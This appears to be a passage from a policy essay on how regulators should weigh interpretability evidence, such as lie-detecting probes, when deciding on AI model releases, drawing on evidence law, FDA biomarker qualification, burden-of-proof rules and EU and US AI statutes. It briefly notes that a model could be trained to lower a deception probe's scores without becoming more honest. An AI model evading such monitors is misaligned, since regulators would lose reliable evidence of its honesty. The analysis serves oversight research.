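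Agencies have built on this in many ways. ACUS's *Use of Federal Rules of Evidence in Federal Agency Adjudications* (1986), a recommendation from the body that advises on federal procedure, counted hundreds of different sets of evidence rules. Some repeated the Act's open standard, some required officials to apply the federal rules "so far as practicable", and some treated those rules only as guidance. ATF's *Evidence*, the federal firearms bureau's rule, is typical of the looser kind: the federal rules are not binding, and the official in charge may relax the ordinary rules when doing so saves time without harming either side's rights.

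States are divided too. The Oklahoma Bar Association describes a horse-racing case in which a court applied something like *Daubert* to an agency's expert evidence without deciding whether it had to. In *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings*, Wang and Cheng (2026) give the example of a nurse who could lose her licence over a colleague's email saying that she smelled of alcohol at work. Florida would admit the email, but a Tennessee judge would probably exclude it as hearsay. When Wang and Cheng surveyed administrative judges in 2023, 47% said they would rather let parties present everything.

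Wang and Cheng think both systems are wrong for agencies. They see little sense in screening evidence when the person who screens it also decides the case, since that person has already seen it. They would replace most screening with guidance on how to weigh evidence and when it is sufficient. For expert evidence, their options include appointing a neutral expert and deferring to the relevant expert community. Deference would not help an AI regulator much at present, because interpretability researchers still disagree about what counts as a lie.

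Their objection is strong against a screen that an official applies after reading the result, but much weaker if the official approves the method first. A regulator reading a risk report isn't normally holding a formal hearing, so US evidence law doesn't require it to screen anything. If it wants a reliability screen, it or the legislature will have to create one.

### How the FDA approves a measure before a drug

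A biomarker is a measurable sign of what is happening in the body, such as the level of a protein in urine. Drug companies often want to use a new biomarker as evidence in trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a process called qualification to decide whether they may. Congress put this process into law in 2016 as section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The applicant, often a group of companies and researchers, makes three submissions. A letter of intent describes the biomarker and the need for it. A qualification plan sets out the existing evidence, the gaps in it and how the applicant will fill them. The full package contains all the results. FDA staff can reject the application at any stage.

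Each application is for a stated *context of use*, meaning the circumstances in which companies would use the biomarker and the decision it would inform. If the FDA qualifies the biomarker, it accepts that people can rely on a specific interpretation of the measure in that context. Any company can then use the biomarker there without proving its validity again. When the FDA qualifies a biomarker, it does not decide whether any drug is safe, and it may not yet have seen the drugs that companies will use the biomarker to test.

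Kidney damage is a good example. Standard blood tests often reveal it late, so researchers looked for earlier signs in urine. In 2008 the FDA accepted seven urinary biomarkers, including a protein called KIM-1, for detecting drug-induced kidney damage in rats, but left their use in human trials to be argued case by case. In 2018 it qualified a combined score from six urinary biomarkers, again including KIM-1, for early trials in healthy volunteers. Researchers could use the score only alongside the traditional tests, and only if they already had reason to suspect that the drug might injure the kidney's tubules.

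Suppose a new drug leaves the score unchanged in 40 volunteers. The result is admissible as evidence about that kind of kidney injury. Its weight depends on things that qualification didn't settle, such as the doses, how long the volunteers took the drug, and how often the score misses real injuries. Whether the drug should go on sale also depends on many other things, including its effects on the liver.

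An AI regulator could qualify a probe similarly. The context of use might be "choosing which coding transcripts staff should check for knowing falsehoods, in models on which the developer has retested the probe". A developer that wanted to cite a clean result as a reason to release a model would need a separate qualification. In 2018 draft guidance, the FDA tied the amount of evidence it requires for a biomarker to the benefit of using it and the harm if it is wrong. Under the same approach, using a probe to justify release would need much stronger evidence than using it to choose transcripts.

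The precedent has limits. By the mid-2020s the FDA had qualified fewer than ten biomarkers, and an AI regulator working at that pace would not finish studying a probe before its model was retired. A kidney biomarker can also be reused because human kidneys work in much the same way from one trial to the next, but developers have to refit a probe for each model. It would probably be better to qualify a procedure than a particular probe. The regulator would approve a way of building the probe, a set of test transcripts and the minimum scores, and the developer would repeat the tests on every new model.

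Unlike a kidney, a model can also be changed to suit the test. A developer could train it, deliberately or by accident, in a way that lowers the probe's scores without making it more honest. The regulator would need to know whether the probe had influenced training, and to withdraw its approval if so. The FDA can likewise modify or rescind a qualification when new information undermines it.

Companies can skip qualification by submitting a biomarker as part of a single drug application. The FDA's reviewers then judge the biomarker and the drug together. An AI regulator does the same when it first assesses a new probe inside a developer's risk report, and it has to be more careful not to let the probe's result influence its opinion of the method.

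### A strict screen or an open door

The best argument for admitting everything is that a regulator's staff are specialists who can handle doubtful evidence, and a strict screen would discard information. A half-tested tool might be the only one to detect a real problem. New methods also need trials on real models, and developers may not bother to run them if the regulator refuses to look at the results.

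The trouble with Shearer's 40%, however, is a reason to have a screen. Without test data, two officials might guess differently at a method's error rate and so treat two developers differently on the same evidence. A screen also gives developers a reason to do the testing, as Faigman argued about courts. But if the regulator publishes a list of approved methods, people may take approval as a sign that the models themselves are safe, much as in the gatekeeper effect.

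The Third Circuit's allowance for ruling later suggests a compromise. A regulator could provisionally accept a result from an untested method and set a deadline for the developer to submit test data. If the data didn't arrive by then, the regulator would remove the result from the safety case and reconsider whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. The deadline would have to fall before the model's release, because a model used by millions of people may be much harder to withdraw than a supporting result.

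### A lower bar for evidence of danger

A regulator could also demand less of a method when it raises an alarm than when it reports a clean result, both because silent failure weakens clean results far more than it weakens alarms and because false alarms and missed problems have different consequences.

Suppose that releasing a flawed model would do 1,000 units of harm, holding back a sound one would cost 10, and a thorough investigation would cost 1 and always find the problem. An investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Without an investigation, holding the model back is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 1%:

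10 / (10 + 1,000) = 0.99%

If an alarm from a doubtful method raised the chance of a flaw from 0.05% to 0.5%, it would justify investigating the model but not blocking it. The figures are invented, but investigating a model will usually cost less than blocking it.

Developers already make choices of this kind. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, describes one from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities. The model sometimes refused a dangerous task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overestimate the model's dangerous abilities rather than miss one. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but objects that OpenAI's report did not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

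The main danger of a lower bar for alarms is that it discourages developers from looking for problems. If an alarm from an untested probe triggers an investigation, but a clean result from the same probe does not count in the developer's favor, running the probe can only hurt the developer. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar incentive not to test in a lawsuit over Workday's software for screening job applicants. The plaintiffs asked for the data that Workday had used to check one tool for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed, although its own fact sheet mentioned statistical tests for bias. The court accepted the reply.

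The regulator could choose some of the tests and require developers to report every result. It could also open an inquiry in response to almost any credible warning, but block a release only if the warning came from a tested method. The standard of reliability would then depend on how the regulator planned to use the evidence, and a rival or campaigner could not stop a release with a dubious probe.

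### Who bears the burden of proof

In the earlier example, one clean result left a 2.6% chance of a hidden problem. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%, it fails and the regulator refuses the release. If the government instead has to show that the model more likely than not has a problem, it falls far short and the release goes ahead. The evidence and its weight are the same in both cases. Any risk between 1% and 50% leads to opposite outcomes under the two rules, and most of the interesting cases for interpretability evidence fall in that range.

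American law on health products uses both approaches. The maker of a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective before selling it. For most dietary supplements, the government has to prove that a product is unsafe before a court will remove it from sale. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute changes this. A law that required a licence for each new model would therefore tend to put the burden on developers, while a law that let developers release models freely unless an agency applied to stop them would tend to put it on the agency.

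Developers have the model, the training records and the money to run tests, so they can usually produce evidence more easily than anyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also argued in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that a failure to find problems can be trusted only if someone gives positive reasons to believe the search was reliable. The developer that ran the search is the natural party to give those reasons.

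A heavy burden of proof could be impossible to meet, however, because nobody has a properly tested detector for strategic deception. A rule that made developers prove to a high standard that a model isn't strategically deceptive could block every capable model, including the safe ones. People who think advanced models are extremely dangerous may welcome that, but those who think the risk is small will see it as a ban that legislators never voted for.

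Lawyers often divide the burden of proof into a burden to produce evidence and a burden to persuade the decision-maker. A legislature could require developers to produce test results and error rates but leave the government to prove that the risk is unacceptable. If a developer failed to produce the evidence, the regulator could block the release for that reason alone, without guessing what the tests would have found.

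### What a written decision should contain

A regulator can record its decisions on admissibility, weight and sufficiency separately. This avoids the ambiguity of ruling only that a defect "goes to weight".

For a clean probe result, the regulator might write that it accepts the result as evidence that the model told few knowing falsehoods during coding tasks. It would give the probe's miss rate on this model and the number of known lies used to estimate it. It might then explain that it gives the result no weight on strategic deception, because nobody has measured a miss rate for that. Finally, it would state the standard of proof, who had to meet it, and whether the evidence as a whole did so. It would also say whether it would have reached the same decision without the probe.

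If researchers discover a fault in the probe six months after the release, the regulator can use that last statement to see at once which approvals depended on the probe. Without such a record, the regulator would have to reconsider every safety case that mentioned it.

Detailed reasons have drawbacks. Officials may reach a decision first and write the reasons to fit. A figure such as 2.6% can also look more precise than the guesses behind it, so a range would often reflect the uncertainty better. A developer that knows which result was decisive may focus on improving that result instead of making the model safer.

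### Who can challenge the evidence

Written reasons help outsiders only if those outsiders can check the evidence behind them. Courts have been reluctant to force companies to disclose how their software works. Cen and colleagues studied TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular suspect. They identified 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

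The choice between *Daubert* and *Frye* made little difference to disclosure, even though *Daubert* includes questions about testing and error rates, which might seem to favour disclosure more. Under *Daubert*, Nebraska's Supreme Court held that the program could be found reliable without independent testing of its code. The three courts that granted access used three different standards: *Frye*, *Daubert* and a Virginia hybrid.

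Two cases under *Frye* show the disagreement over access to source code. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court refused access because the defence's expert seemed to understand the method from published papers and patents, and because peer-reviewed validation studies existed. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court noted that the program's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven studies the prosecution relied on. The defence also had evidence from a similar program, FST. After a court ordered the release of FST's code, an audit found that the program dropped some of the less informative data, a step that the published description of the method hadn't mentioned and that later proved to overstate the evidence of guilt.

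The defence in *Pickett* could make this argument only because somebody had already examined FST's internals. Cen and colleagues call the general problem a "Catch-22" in which people need evidence of a fault to get access but need access to find the fault. The refusals don't show that TrueAllele was wrong in those cases, and the three decisions granting access were among the more recent, so courts may be changing. But the case for secrecy would be at least as strong for a leading AI company, whose model weights are worth far more than a DNA program.

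A regulator has options that a defendant doesn't. When Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud came under suspicion, the state's Auditor General reviewed 22,000 cases, which no single claimant could have done, and found an error rate of 93%. Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, an outside evaluator might not need a model's weights to check a probe if the developer agreed to run the evaluator's own labelled transcripts through the model and return the scores. The evaluator would need some assurance that the developer had used the right model and probe.

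Even an evaluator with very good access may be unable to share what it saw. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

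Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so readers can't check whether METR chose the best one. The evidence wasn't from interpretability, but redacting a probe result would create the same problem. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders who doubt either judgement have little of the evidence METR weighed, so they have to decide how much to trust METR. In its earlier report on four companies, by contrast, METR could say that no redactions had mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

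Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and Anthropic refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

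Byrne's request seems reasonable, because keeping a document from competitors doesn't require keeping it from everyone. The FDA routinely reviews trade secrets that it is not allowed to publish. An AI regulator with similar powers could examine the evidence and let a few outside experts challenge it under a duty of confidence. The public would still have to trust those experts, but at least the developer wouldn't have chosen them.

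### What the EU and US rules require

Martino Lena explains that since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Its evaluators can request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

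The Act divides the burden of proof between the Commission and developers. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but they don't need the AI Office's approval before a release. If the Commission's own evaluation gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk, which is a lower bar than proving that the model is dangerous. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities serious enough to bring it under the stricter rules, and a developer who disagrees must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception.

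Most developers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code requires model evaluations to be rigorous, which includes being reproducible and valid outside the test. It also requires developers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and to justify the decision. The first requirement resembles a reliability screen, and the second resembles a finding of sufficiency. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and Martino Lena complains that they also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to disregard results from evaluations that aren't rigorous.

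The Act has other rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people for credit. Their developers must document how the systems work and explain how to interpret the outputs, and people affected by some decisions have a right to an explanation. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranks explanation methods against these duties, but warns that a good score does not prove legal compliance.

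US law requires less before a release. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they don't have to persuade anyone that a model is safe. To penalize a developer for breaking the law, the Attorney General has to sue and prove the violation. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further by forbidding the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would still have had to prove the violation, and the version that the governor signed dropped the ban.

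US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme and handed over the information it required. Developers would have to produce evidence, but the bill sets no level of safety that the evidence must establish.

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for stronger controls: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. A statute could let the government block training unless the developer shows that it is safe, or only after the government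 shows that it is dangerous. That choice would affect the outcome of many decisions.

Of these rules, only the EU's Code comes close to distinguishing a valid method from sufficient proof, and it leaves developers to draw the distinction. The American laws and bills mainly cover disclosure, testing and the power to intervene. A developer could comply with California's law by publishing an accurate summary of a clean probe result, even if no one had tested the probe on that model.
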